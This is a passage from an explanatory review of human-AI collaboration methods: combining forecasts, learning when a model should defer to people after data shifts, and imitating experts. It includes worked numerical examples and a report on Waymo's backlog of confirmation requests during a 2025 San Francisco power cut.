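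Lage and colleagues call this "human feature integration". The system has a long list of possible questions but may ask each person only a few, perhaps fewer than ten. It has to choose the questions that will most improve the prediction for that person, without knowing the outcome. One option is to pick whichever question should most reduce its uncertainty. It also has to estimate the answers to the questions it leaves out. To learn how answers to a question relate to the outcome, it needs training data from people who answered that question, and those data are expensive to collect.

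*User Studies in Human-Feature-Integration* (Li, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2025) tested some of the assumptions behind this. In one study, 41 people suggested facts that might help an AI predict their salary. Many resembled features in existing salary data, but others, such as industry certifications, did not. In another, 58 people answered 22 yes-or-no questions about their health and habits, and rated even this short list as fairly high effort. Most also preferred to let a computer choose which facts to give the model, although they felt confident in their own choices. The studies did not show whether the extra facts improve predictions.

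Language models may make some of this easier. A conventional model needs a column for testosterone treatment and enough patients with that column filled in. A language model may already have learned from medical texts how testosterone affects haemoglobin, and it can generate questions about the treatment in ordinary words. MAI-DxO, the diagnostic system described earlier, chose its own questions in simulated consultations. But another language model supplied the answers in place of a patient, so MAI-DxO wasn't tested on people who forget things, misunderstand the question or have a reason to lie.

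### No free lunch

Collecting these data takes more effort than having the human and the algorithm each state a probability and combining the two by a fixed rule, such as taking the average or trusting whoever is more confident. However, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) show in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no such rule is safe, even if both sides are perfectly calibrated. Perfect calibration means, for example, that exactly 10% of the cases to which someone gives a probability of 10% turn out positive.

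They call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the worse of the two forecasters, whatever the situation. This is a low bar, since complementarity requires beating the better one. Their theorem is that any reliable rule must always go with the same forecaster's yes-or-no answer, except possibly when the other one is completely certain. (It covers fixed rules that turn two or more probabilities into a yes-or-no answer without any randomness.)

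An example with 125 invented patients shows what goes wrong:

| Algorithm's forecast | Doctor's forecast | Patients | Fall ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 60% | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 10% | 90 | 0 |
| 60% | 60% | 15 | 5 |

Both forecasters are calibrated. Each gives 100 patients a 10% risk, and 10 of them fall ill. Each gives the other 25 patients a 60% risk, and 15 of them fall ill. If each predicts illness whenever its forecast is above 50%, it classifies 105 of the 125 patients correctly, or 84%. If the hospital instead uses whichever forecast is more confident, it uses the 10% whenever the two disagree and predicts no illness. They disagree on 20 patients, all of whom fall ill, so the hospital's accuracy is only 76%, lower than either forecaster's. Averaging gives the same result, since the average of 60% and 10% is 35%, which is still below 50%.

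A forecast of 10% is right on average over all the patients who receive it, but it can be wrong for the few whom the other forecaster puts at 60%. With records of both forecasts and the outcomes, the hospital could learn that patients fall ill when the two disagree and mostly stay well when they agree. Predictions based on this pattern would be right for 120 of the 125 patients, or 96%. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to systems that learn from such records. Peng and colleagues name learning to defer and the method of Alur and colleagues as examples.

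The theorem also doesn't apply when a forecaster is completely certain. If a calibrated forecaster gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, no further information can change that probability, so it is safe to follow them. A hospital could let the algorithm decide by default and have the doctor step in only when the doctor is certain, as with Meehl's broken leg. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because the doctor's judgments at that level may still be mostly wrong for the patients on whom the doctor and the algorithm disagree. People are also sometimes wrong when they feel certain, in which case they aren't calibrated and the guarantee fails.

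Independent errors can help too. Three people who are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, are right 78% of the time by majority vote. But a doctor and an algorithm may not err independently, since they often rely on much of the same information. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves that if the correlation between a person's errors and an algorithm's is above a critical value, no way of combining their answers achieves complementarity, meaning better performance than either has alone. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives similar conditions and reports that current models don't naturally meet them on a range of real-world forecasting benchmarks. Prompting the models to make errors that offset people's had little effect.

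Learning from joint records is therefore the most practical option for most systems, whether the records contain experts' forecasts or the actions they intended to take. But a learned rule is valid only while the pattern behind it lasts. In the last example, the hospital learned to predict illness whenever the doctor and the algorithm disagreed. If the doctor leaves, or a new kind of patient arrives on whom the algorithm's 60% is usually a mistake, the same rule could start causing false alarms. Alur and colleagues list this limitation of their method, which assumes that the distribution of cases doesn't change over time.

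## How can a system hand decisions to people after the data change?

The methods in the last section all learn from past cases, so a change in the data affects the router as well as the model. To decide whether to defer, the router has to estimate how well the model and the person would each do on a new case. It has little basis for either estimate when the case is unlike the training data, which is often when the model most needs help.

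Suppose a hospital's model is right for 90% of patients and the doctors for 85%. The hospital then starts admitting many patients of a kind that used to make up one in a thousand. For these patients, the model is right 60% of the time and the doctors 80%, so the router should send them all to the doctors. But even with 10,000 training cases, the router learned from only about ten such patients, and the doctors would have been right for roughly two more of them than the model. The router could easily miss such a small difference and leave these patients to the model, as it does most others.

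### Deferring when the model is unsure

The simplest rule, which needs no trained router, is to defer to a person whenever the model's confidence (the probability it gives its top answer) falls below a threshold. But that confidence comes from a model trained on the old data. If the model assigns 95% probability to its answers for the new patients but gets only 60% right, the system will decide those cases itself unless the threshold is so high that it defers nearly everyone.

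Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, analysed this rule for pairs of classifiers, where a small one passes some cases to a larger, more expensive one. The mathematics is the same if the second classifier is a person. The best rule adds a cost to the one from the last section, so the system defers if the second classifier's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than the cost of consulting it.

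The confidence rule uses only the first classifier's confidence. It works well if the second classifier is about equally accurate on every case, because deferring then helps most where the first is weakest. It works badly if the second is a specialist, because the system will also defer hard cases outside the specialty. If some labels are random, the rule wastes consultations on cases that neither classifier can get right. Under distribution shift, the first classifier's confidence may also be wrong.

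To test the effect of a shift, Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a small and a large network on photographs from 100 categories. Common categories had 500 training images each and rare ones had 50, but the test set had equal numbers from every category. The large network coped better with the rare categories. The researchers also trained a third, very small network to predict from the small network's output which of the two would be right. Using this prediction to decide when to defer gave higher accuracy than the confidence rule for the same number of deferrals. The advantage was clearer when more of the categories were rare, and there was little or none when no categories were rare.

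This was a mild shift, because the training data included every category. The paper leaves out-of-distribution cases to future work. The small router could also overfit. In a test where the second network specialized in dogs, the router did much better on its training data than on new images.

Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, ran similar tests on photographs and medical images. With clean data, the rules performed about equally well. With skewed categories, random labels or a specialist as the second network, the confidence rule did consistently worse than the paper's proposed learned router. However, a router trained to predict which network would be right, as in the earlier study, failed badly on one set of medical images, so learned routers are not always robust either.

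The researchers in this newer study also trained the routers on clean data, without the skew or random labels that affected the two classifiers. A real router may not have such data. The results therefore show what a router can do when its training data resemble the test cases, but not how it would do if trained only on the old data. The "expert" was also always another network.

### Estimating what an untried policy would earn

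Gao and colleagues address the shift directly, in a problem harder than classification. Their system learns which action to choose, such as which offer to make to a customer, from records of what people did and what reward followed. As in the earlier lending example, nobody knows what reward the other actions would have brought.

They deal with this by inverse propensity weighting. The propensity π₀(a|x) is the probability that the human decision-makers choose action a for a case with features x. A new policy π would choose it with probability π(a|x). The estimated average reward of the new policy over N past cases is

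(1/N) Σ rᵢ · wᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ|xᵢ)

Actions that people rarely took but the new policy would take often count for more.

Suppose a shop has 100 regular and 100 occasional customers. Its staff offered a discount to 80 of the regulars, 20 of whom bought something, and to 20 of the occasional customers, 15 of whom bought something. So 35% of those who got the discount bought something. But this group consists mostly of regulars, on whom the discount had less effect. To estimate what would happen if everyone got the discount, we divide each purchase by the chance that such a customer was offered one:

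(20/0.8 + 15/0.2) / 200 = (25 + 75) / 200 = 50%

Each occasional customer who got the discount now counts five times. The estimate therefore depends heavily on 20 people, and one more purchase among them would raise it by 2.5 percentage points.

The method assumes that the records contain every fact that influenced both the action and the reward. This assumption fails if staff acted on a private feature that also affects the reward. (A later section covers methods that drop this assumption.) The method also needs every action to have had some chance of being chosen for every kind of case. If the staff had never offered the discount to occasional customers, there would be no purchases to weight up.

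People often make the same choice every time, and Gao and colleagues suggest treating this as a sign of expertise. For problems with two actions and two possible rewards, their system can assume that an action people never chose would have earned the lower reward. They checked this assumption against two sets of human labels. The average reward was 0.9995 out of a possible 1 on the photographs where people's choices were almost perfectly predictable, and 0.478 out of a possible 0.5 on social media posts that might be offensive. The assumption becomes riskier after the data change, because a choice that used to be right every time may now be wrong, and the system would have no record of anyone trying the alternative.

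The weights also don't correct for a change in the mix of cases. Suppose 90% of next year's customers are regulars. If everyone gets the discount, 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 75% = 30% of them will buy, but the estimate from last year's data is still 50%. The shop could correct for this with a second set of weights based on how common each kind of customer has become, but that would not help with a kind of customer who never appeared in the old data.

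### Training the policy and the router together

The system has a policy π and a router, where d(x) is the probability that the router sends a case to a person. Training chooses both to maximize

Σ [ d(xᵢ) · (rᵢ − C) + (1 − d(xᵢ)) · wᵢ · rᵢ ]

where C is the cost of a human decision. The first part is what people actually earned, less their cost. The second is the weighted estimate of what the policy would earn. In use, the system sends a case to a person if d(x) is above one half. As with the classifiers described in the last section, training the two together lets the policy specialize in cases it will keep.

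Gao and colleagues first tested this without a shift in the data, on sentences from biomedical articles that five annotators had each labelled. Each correct label on the 300 test sentences earned 1 point. When 0.1 points were deducted for each human label, the joint system scored 240, the algorithm alone 231 and people alone 220. Without the deduction, the joint system scored 250, the same as people alone.

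However, "people alone" meant an annotator picked at random for each sentence, and the annotators' accuracy ranged from 64% to 93%. With 0.1 points deducted for each sentence given to a person, always using the best annotator would have earned about 249 points (0.93 × 300 − 30), more than the joint system. A version that could choose between individual annotators learned to avoid the worst one and earned 245, still slightly less than the best annotator alone. At that deduction, an employer who already knew which annotator was best would have gained nothing from either system.

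### Sending unfamiliar cases to people

To handle data that may shift, Gao and colleagues add a detector in front of the router. The detector learns a boundary around the training cases, using only their features. If a new case falls outside the boundary, it goes to a person, whatever the router would have done. The policy and the router stay the same.

The detector has a setting that determines how different a case must be to count as unfamiliar. The researchers choose it with a small set of data from after the shift, by maximizing

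Σ over familiar cases [ d(x) · (r − C) + (1 − d(x)) · w · r ] + Σ over unfamiliar cases (r − C)

Tuning the policy on new cases lets it keep unfamiliar cases if it seems to do better on them than people do. But people must already have decided those new cases, and the outcomes must be known, so a hospital could not do this tuning on the day its patients changed.

They ran three kinds of test. The table gives total rewards, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

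| Test | People alone | Algorithm alone | Joint system | With the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented data, small shift | 1,821 | 5,090 | 5,322 | 5,253 |
| Invented data, large shift | 1,821 | 2,555 | 2,654 | 2,978 |
| Digits, from street photographs to handwriting | 34,835 | 30,098 | 35,109 | 35,120 |
| Digits, from handwriting to street photographs | 43,066 | 6,083 | 19,912 | 43,066 |
| Real annotators, 30% of data for training | 425 | 347 | 327 | 425 |
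| Real annotators, 50% | 274 | 233 | 252 | 274 |
| Real annotators, 70% | 118 | 113 | 111 | 118 |

(A human decision cost 0.05 in the digit rows.)

The largest effect came when the system was trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and tested on SVHN, which contains house numbers photographed from the street. The algorithm was right on about 9% of the test images, slightly worse than guessing among ten digits. That percentage assumes about 70,000 test images, a number inferred from how the human total falls as the cost per decision rises. The joint system earned about as much as sending 37% of the images to people at random would have. Its router had also learned from handwriting and often left images to an algorithm that could not read them. With the detector, the system sent every image to people and earned exactly what they would have earned alone.

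The people in this test were simulated. In each run, the researchers drew their accuracy at random from between 40% and 80% and kept it the same for handwriting and street photographs, because both are simple images. Real people might find blurred house numbers harder. Sending them the images would still have been right, because they needed an accuracy of only just above about 14% to beat the algorithm, even counting the cost of their time. If people and the algorithm were closer in accuracy, assuming that people do equally well on both kinds of image could determine the result.

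The tests with real annotators used the biomedical sentences again, split so that the training and test sentences had different mixes of features. With 30% of the data for training, the joint system did worse than the algorithm alone. The detector again sent everything to people. These tests didn't have to assume how accurate people would be, because the annotators had labelled the test sentences. But they had labelled all the sentences in the same project, and nothing changed for them between training and test. The experiment therefore shows that people did better than a model trained on a different mix of sentences, but not how well people cope with a shift.

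In the last four rows of the table, the joint system only matched people, which isn't complementarity. An organisation could have got the same result by switching the algorithm off. It wouldn't have needed a detector to find this out, because the annotator tests used 150 cases from after the shift for tuning, and the same cases would have allowed a direct comparison between people and the joint system. Gao and colleagues didn't include choosing by direct comparison among their baselines, so it is unclear how much the detector contributed.

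A direct comparison can only detect fairly large differences, though. If exactly one of the two sides is right in 45 of 150 cases, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to show that an algorithm has stopped working, but not to distinguish a three-point lead for either side from chance.

The invented data come closer to showing what a detector could add. Each case had two features, and the best action depended on both, but the simulated people looked at only one. After the largest shift, the system with the detector earned more than people or the algorithm alone. It also earned 324 more than the joint system without the detector, but that is only about 1.3 standard errors if the runs were independent. The tuning mattered here because nearly all the test cases were far from the training data, so sending every unfamiliar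 case to people would have reduced the reward to about 1,821.

This kind of detector also misses pure concept shift, because it compares only features. After the switch to a new troponin test described earlier, it would classify the patients as familiar, and an outdated router and policy would still handle their cases.

### Learning while the changes continue

A system that keeps learning after deployment could adapt to such changes if it receives data on the outcomes of its decisions. Several papers from 2026 develop methods for this, and the methods differ in what they allow to change.

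*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) covers a setting where both the mix of cases and the experts can change. Experts may be unavailable at times, and their accuracy may drift. For each case, the system either answers or picks one of the available experts. It then learns only whether that choice was right, not what the other experts would have said.

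With so little feedback, the system has to experiment, or it would never discover that an expert who did poorly last month has improved. It takes the option that seems best with probability 1 − γ and otherwise picks at random among all the options, including its own possible answers. To learn from the results, it divides each result by the probability it had of choosing that option, much as in the shop example.

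The paper proves a limit on the system's regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best single rule of a certain kind, chosen with hindsight. Under the paper's assumptions, expected regret over T cases grows no faster than T^(2/3). Average regret per case therefore shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/3), so halving the limit on it can take eight times as many cases. Four times as many are enough if one option is nearly always clearly the best.

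Even with this guarantee, a system could get half its cases wrong. Suppose one expert is always right in the first half of the year and always wrong in the second, and another expert is the reverse. If nothing in the record shows the date, the best single rule is right only half the time, and a system that matches it has no regret. The theory also assumes that the link from features to outcomes is fixed, unless the features include whatever changes it, such as the date. It therefore doesn't cover a concept shift from an unrecorded cause.

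Dang and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 news stories in four categories. Each of three simulated experts always recognised two of the categories and guessed on the others, and their specialties gradually changed. The system mostly consulted experts on stories they could classify, and its overall accuracy rose over time. But it chose an option at random for half of the stories at first and still did so for about 3% at the end, roughly 6,100 stories in all. Random choices do no harm when sorting news stories. A hospital could perhaps choose at random which doctor sees a patient, but it could not choose a diagnosis that way.

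Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose another approach for time series, such as daily electricity demand, in *Learning to Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*. A switching state-space model assumes that the world moves between a few hidden regimes, and that each expert has a typical pattern of errors in each regime. The system keeps a running estimate of the current regime.

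The benefit is that one expert's error can be informative about the others. Imagine a calm and a stormy regime, with a 10% chance that the current one is stormy. Expert A makes large errors on 10% of calm days and 60% of stormy ones, and expert B does best in storms. If A has just made a large error, the chance of a stormy regime rises to

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 40%

so the system should now expect more from B, although it hasn't consulted B at all. The method needs the true outcome after every step, but a forecast only from the expert it consulted. The approach also depends on the regimes being a good description of the changes. A completely new situation would not match the error pattern of any regime the system had learned.

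### When only the experts change

In some workplaces, experts' accuracy changes even though the cases stay much the same. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 83% of healthy patients in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. A system that uses only a radiologist's average accuracy to decide when to defer would send them too few cases in the early morning and too many in the late morning.

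The system assumes that the link from features to outcomes is stable and that only the expert's accuracy varies. One version learns a separate rule for when to defer to the expert at each position in a work session. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information from case to case and is updated with whether the expert was right about the last deferred case. Training requires the expert's answers to a long sequence of cases in their original order.

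Mou and colleagues tested a system that classified sequences of 50 photographs with help from a simulated expert, whose accuracy followed that of one of three real annotators over their sessions. With a recurrent router instead of an ordinary one, the system's accuracy rose from 90.4% to 93.7% for the first annotator, from 91.5% to 93.7% for the second and from 93.9% to 94.8% for the third. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers, but each annotator had given only 200, so the smallest gain could have been chance.

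Most of this gain came from learning how the expert's accuracy usually changes during a session. When the researchers withheld all feedback on whether the expert was right, the system's accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the researchers made the expert's accuracy drop unexpectedly, but it added no more than 0.58 points. What the system learned is therefore useful if the expert tires in the same way every day, but much less so if they fall ill or start using unfamiliar equipment.

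Drift may also be smaller in practice than in these tests. The photograph data came from 2,571 people, and the paper identifies nine who passed the attention checks but still lost more than ten points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their session. In a second test, with chest X-rays, the simulated radiologist followed a published pattern of fatigue over a working week, but the researchers exaggerated the changes to make the methods easier to tell apart. The chance of ranking an X-ray with a given finding above one without it rose from 0.79 to 0.84, and the improvement in a real department would probably be smaller.

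This system also learns about an expert only from the cases it defers to them, so it could fail to detect that a tired radiologist has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case just to check. This is the same remedy as random experimentation, but it is easier to accept because the case still goes to a professional.

Staff also leave, and a router trained on one team may not suit the next. *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) describes a method that doesn't require training a router. A model produces a set of plausible answers, large enough to include the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set contains one answer, the system accepts it. Otherwise, it consults the expert with the best record of telling those particular answers apart. If the possibilities are "cat" and "dog", it may choose someone who is mediocre overall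 but rarely confuses the two. The system can add a new colleague without retraining, using only a record of their past answers.

On photographs, this method was slightly more accurate than the best expert, and it gave each expert it consulted up to 11 times fewer cases than if it had always turned to the most accurate ones. For this result, Bary and colleagues gave the system each expert's answers to all the other photographs, more than an employer would have for a new recruit. The method also doesn't protect against a shift in the cases, because its 95% guarantee requires new cases to come from the same distribution as those used to set it up. After a shift, an overconfident model may produce a single wrong answer, in which case the system consults no expert.

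### When too many cases are unfamiliar at once

The methods so far mostly penalize the use of people's time without limiting it. In Gao and colleagues' objective, the penalty is the same for the ten-thousandth human decision as for the first. The best choice under that objective was to send about 70,000 digits to people, which would have taken them nearly 200 hours at ten seconds each.

An organisation can set a threshold so that the system defers 2% of cases to people, but the share will only stay near 2% while the kinds of cases stay the same. Suppose a company handles 1,000 cases a day, of which 20 normally need review, and its reviewers can manage 50. If a shift in the data makes 30% of the cases unfamiliar, 300 a day will need review and the backlog will grow by 250 every day, though some of the waiting cases may need a decision within minutes.

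This happened to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across a large part of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm the decision. In a blog post a few days later, the company reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but that the outage had caused a spike in requests for confirmation. This created a backlog, and some cars waited so long for a reply that they added to the congestion.

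Waymo said it had introduced these confirmations out of caution when it had fewer cars, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. Each request may have been reasonable, since a second opinion is useful at an unusual junction, but too many came at once. The post doesn't give the number of requests or the length of the delays, so we can't tell how many more staff would have been enough.

Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. A car can detect that a junction's traffic light is off, but not that the whole district has lost power. A person who had heard about the power cut had information the car lacked, and Waymo's change adds that information to the car's data.

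Other organisations could do something similar, because cases that become unfamiliar at the same time often have a common cause. A laboratory manager could report once that the troponin test has changed, instead of leaving doctors to review every positive result separately. This would save people a lot of time, but a mistake in the manager's report would affect every case that relies on it, so it would be sensible to have people check a random sample of those cases as well.

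Someone also has to decide in advance what the system does while it waits for a person. A lender can usually leave an application until the next day. A car can stop, but not safely everywhere, and a patient with suspected sepsis may need treatment before a doctor can review the case. An uncertain decision by the model may then be better than a good one that comes too late.

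## Can a model learn the expert's advantage by imitation?

When people take over cases after a shift, they leave a record of their decisions. A model trained on these records might learn to handle such cases itself, so that fewer need a person. This can work when the expert's advantage is in coping with the shift, because the expert and the model see the same x and the expert's decisions show what to do with it. It mostly fails when the advantage comes from private features, because the model's input lacks the fact the expert relied on. The main exception is a task with many steps, in which later events can reveal that fact.

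### Labelling the new cases

The simplest method is to have people label the new cases, then retrain the model on their labels. A hospital can get a doctor's opinion the same day, but it may take months to learn the outcome.

In the last section's invented hospital, the old model judged 60% of a newly common kind of patient correctly, and the doctors judged 80% correctly. How much it helps to retrain the model on the doctors' yes-or-no answers depends on what kind of errors the doctors make. If their errors fall at random among similar patients, the most common answer for each type of patient is correct, and a model with enough labels can learn it and become more accurate than the doctors. If all the doctors misjudge the same fifth of the patients, the model will learn to misjudge them too, and its accuracy can reach at most 80%, which is still much better than the old model's 60%.

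Which cases people label also matters. If they see only the cases where the model has low confidence, they never correct its high-confidence errors. Having them label a random sample as well would help catch those errors.

### Training on the spread of people's answers

Most training datasets have one label per case, usually the majority's. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) also recorded how much people disagreed. They collected 511,400 judgements of 10,000 tiny photographs in ten categories, about 51 per photograph, to create CIFAR10H, the set of human labels mentioned earlier.

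Suppose 60% of people call a blurry photograph a cat and 40% call it a dog. Ordinary training pushes the network towards 100% for "cat". Peterson and colleagues instead minimized

loss = −Σ (share of people who chose c) · log(network's probability for c), summed over the categories c

This is lowest when the network also gives 60% to "cat" and 40% to "dog". They hoped a network that had learned what people easily confuse would guess more sensibly about unfamiliar pictures.

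They trained eight types of network with each kind of label, and tested them on photographs that differed more and more from the training set. In the most distant set, the "horses" included zebras and the "deer" included gazelles and ibexes. The table shows averages over the networks:

| Test photographs | Accuracy, one label | Accuracy, spread of answers | Log loss, one label | Log loss, spread of answers |
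|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the original collection | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Most distant set | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

The gain in accuracy grew with the shift, but it was small. Log loss, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, improved more. Networks trained on the spread of answers were much less confident when wrong and only slightly less when right. That would help a system that defers to people whenever the model's confidence is low.

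People had labelled only the training photographs, so the networks improved on the distant set without any human answers about it. Softening the labels without human answers gave part of the gain. When the researchers fine-tuned one type of network, its log loss on 2,000 new photographs was 0.59 with ordinary labels, 0.53 with a method that blends labels automatically and 0.48 with the human answers. Using the average human answers for each category gave 0.49. For this network, knowing which categories people confuse, such as cats and dogs, helped nearly as much as knowing which photographs confused them, which is encouraging for a hospital that can't get 51 opinions on every scan.

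These networks were small and trained on only 9,000 photographs at a time. A current model may already have learned from its much larger training set which things look alike.

### Copying people's sense of similarity

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) used models that had already seen far more data. A vision model represents each image as a list of numbers, and it treats images with similar lists as alike. One of the tested models put lizards close to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background, whereas people group lizards with other animals.

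The researchers started from an existing collection of human judgements in which people saw three objects and picked the odd one out. They then followed three steps:

1. Adjust a large "teacher" model so that its similarities predict people's choices. If the similarities of the three possible pairs are 2, 1 and 0, the model gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% of being the pair that belongs together.
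2. Have the teacher judge a huge number of new triplets of photographs, each with two images from one cluster and one from another.
3. Train other models to give the same probabilities as the teacher, while keeping their weights close to the original ones.

The teacher was needed because the human data covered only 1,854 objects. Training the other models directly on the human choices usually made them worse at recognising new categories.

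The researchers tested the models under shift on the BREEDS benchmarks, in which a category keeps its name but its members change. A classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles. Accuracy improved for every model on all four benchmarks. It also rose by up to 9.5 points on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify.

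The supplement to an earlier version, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), reports more mixed results. The average gain was 1.8 points on corrupted images and 1.4 points on artistic renditions, and the SigLIP models got slightly worse on both. SigLIP2, a newer and stronger model, still improved in most of the BREEDS tests, but the effect was negligible or harmful on the other out-of-distribution collections. This fits the earlier finding that the best vision models have caught up with people on many distorted images, which leaves them less to learn by imitation.

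It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the human judgements. Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the procedure with a teacher trained without them. This gave most of the improvement in learning a category from a single example, and adding the human judgements gave a small but statistically significant further gain. The supplement does not report the same comparison for BREEDS. However, even the teacher improved on BREEDS when the researchers trained it on its own human-adjusted judgements, which suggests that the human data helped.

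The equivalent in medicine would be to ask doctors which two of three patients are most alike. Doctors could judge past patients this way before any shift in the data, but someone would have to test whether their answers help a model with new patients.

### Imitative generalisation

Those methods use people's answers without the reasoning behind them. Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes proposed a scheme that uses human judgement to choose between explanations of the data. In Barnes's example, from *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, every husky in the old photographs stands on snow, but some in the new ones stand on grass. The descriptions "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is any picture with a lot of white at the bottom" fit the old photographs equally well, so a network may learn either, although a person would find the second absurd.

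The scheme searches for a guide g, such as a set of written instructions, that maximizes

log(plausibility of g) + Σ log(probability people give the correct label when they see x and use g)

where the sum runs over the old cases. People then use the best guide to label a sample of new cases, and a model learns to copy those answers. Since nobody could judge millions of candidate guides by hand, other models learn to imitate people's judgements of plausibility and their use of each guide. Every model is trained on the kind of case it will handle, so no network has to generalize across the shift by itself. The people do that, with the guide's help.

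Some invented numbers show how the two terms trade off. Suppose people find the fluffy-dog description 1,000 times as plausible as the snow rule, which gives it a lead of ln(1,000) = 6.9. They give the correct label a probability of 90% when using the description, because some huskies are hard to recognise from one sentence, and 99% when using the snow rule. Each old photograph then reduces the description's lead by ln(0.99/0.90) = 0.095, so the snow rule scores higher once there are 73 photographs. If a better description raised the 90% to 98%, it would keep its lead for about 680 photographs.

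The scheme therefore depends on finding guides that are both sensible and precise, which Barnes considers its core difficulty. Good guides are hard to search for because text has no gradient to follow, and long guides take people a long time to use. Some knowledge may not fit into words. For example, most people can recognise a friend's face, but few could write instructions that would let a stranger recognise it.

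Barnes also considers using a neural network as the guide, with notes on what its parts detect. People could then run the network instead of following pages of instructions. But a note might mislabel a snow detector as a "husky detector", and the mistake wouldn't show on the old photographs. To catch it, people would have to notice that the detector responds to white pixels and ignores ears and fur. It isn't clear that such notes could make a large network understandable enough for that.

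Human error is another problem, which the post barely covers. The less skilled bail judges described earlier were more likely to detain defendants from out of state, although being from out of state did little to predict misconduct. If the old data contained few such defendants, a guide written to suit those judges would preserve the mistake. People can also misapply a good guide, and the final model would copy their errors. Because the guide has to fit the old data, it may also be wrong after a concept shift unless people know what has changed.

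The post describes the idea as more a research proposal than an algorithm and reports no experiments. Language models can now write candidate guides quickly, which should make the search easier, but people would still have to judge whether the guides are plausible.

### When the imitator can't see the reason

Suppose a driver reaches a fork every morning where one of the two roads is blocked, and each is equally likely to be open. The driver hears on the radio which road is open and always takes it. A model learns from silent video of these trips, in which the fork looks the same every morning and the driver goes left half the time.

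A perfect imitator therefore also goes left half the time, whichever road is open, and is right on

½ · ½ + ½ · ½ = ½

of mornings. The expert is never wrong, and more video would not close the gap.

If the left road is open on 80% of mornings, the imitator goes left 80% of the time and is right on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of mornings. Always going left would be right on 80%. So matching how often the expert makes each choice can be worse than always making the expert's most common choice.

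The videos also omit actions that the imitator needs but the expert doesn't. Suppose a driver could stop to check a traffic sign, and that taking the open road earns 1 point and stopping loses 0.1. If the roads are equally likely to be open, the imitator would earn 0.9 points each morning by checking the sign, compared with an average of 0.5 by guessing. But the expert already knows which road is open and never stops, so the imitator never sees anyone check the sign.

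One remedy is to hide the information from the expert too. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) tests this with robots and video games, and reports that what experts can see while demonstrating affects how well the copied policy does on new tasks. A driver without a radio would have to stop at the sign, and the video would show the stop. The imitator would then learn a good way to act without the private feature, but would still lack that feature.

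Sometimes other recorded facts can stand in for the missing one. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives an algorithm for deciding whether proper imitation is possible, and also has an example of a driver who reacts to sounds missing from the video. Someone must supply the algorithm with a correct diagram of which variables influence which.

### When events reveal the missing fact

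If the imitator takes the wrong road and meets the roadblock, it finds out what the driver heard on the radio and can turn round. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, analyse tasks like this, in which a hidden fact stays the same throughout an episode and the imitator gradually gets evidence about it. They prove that, with suitable training, the imitator's average performance can approach the expert's as the episode gets longer. This requires that early mistakes be recoverable and that the imitator use the history of the episode, not just the current situation.

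This doesn't help if the hidden fact changes at every step and leaves no trace in later observations. It also doesn't help a model that imitates an emergency physician and makes one decision per patient, because the evidence that a patient was frail would arrive only after the model had sent them home.

Even when the history contains the answer, a model trained to predict the expert can draw the wrong conclusion from it. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain why with an example in which one box contains a prize, another contains a frog, and the expert knows which is which. A model that sees the expert open box 1 can correctly infer that the prize is there. But if the model picks box 1 at random and treats its own choice as the expert's, it predicts a prize with certainty, although the chance is still 50%.

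The mistake can persist through repeated failure. In another of their examples there are five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. If the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing, the correct update uses only the result:

P(arm 3 is best) = (0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75) = 8%

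A model that treats the pull as the expert's also multiplies by the chance that the expert would have made it:

P(arm 3 is best) = (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 33%

The probability started at 20%, so losing has made the model more confident in arm 3. Further losses make it worse:

| Losses in a row on arm 3 | Correct probability that arm 3 is best | If the model treats its pulls as the expert's |
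|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 8% | 33% |
| 2 | 3% | 50% |
| 3 | 1% | 67% |

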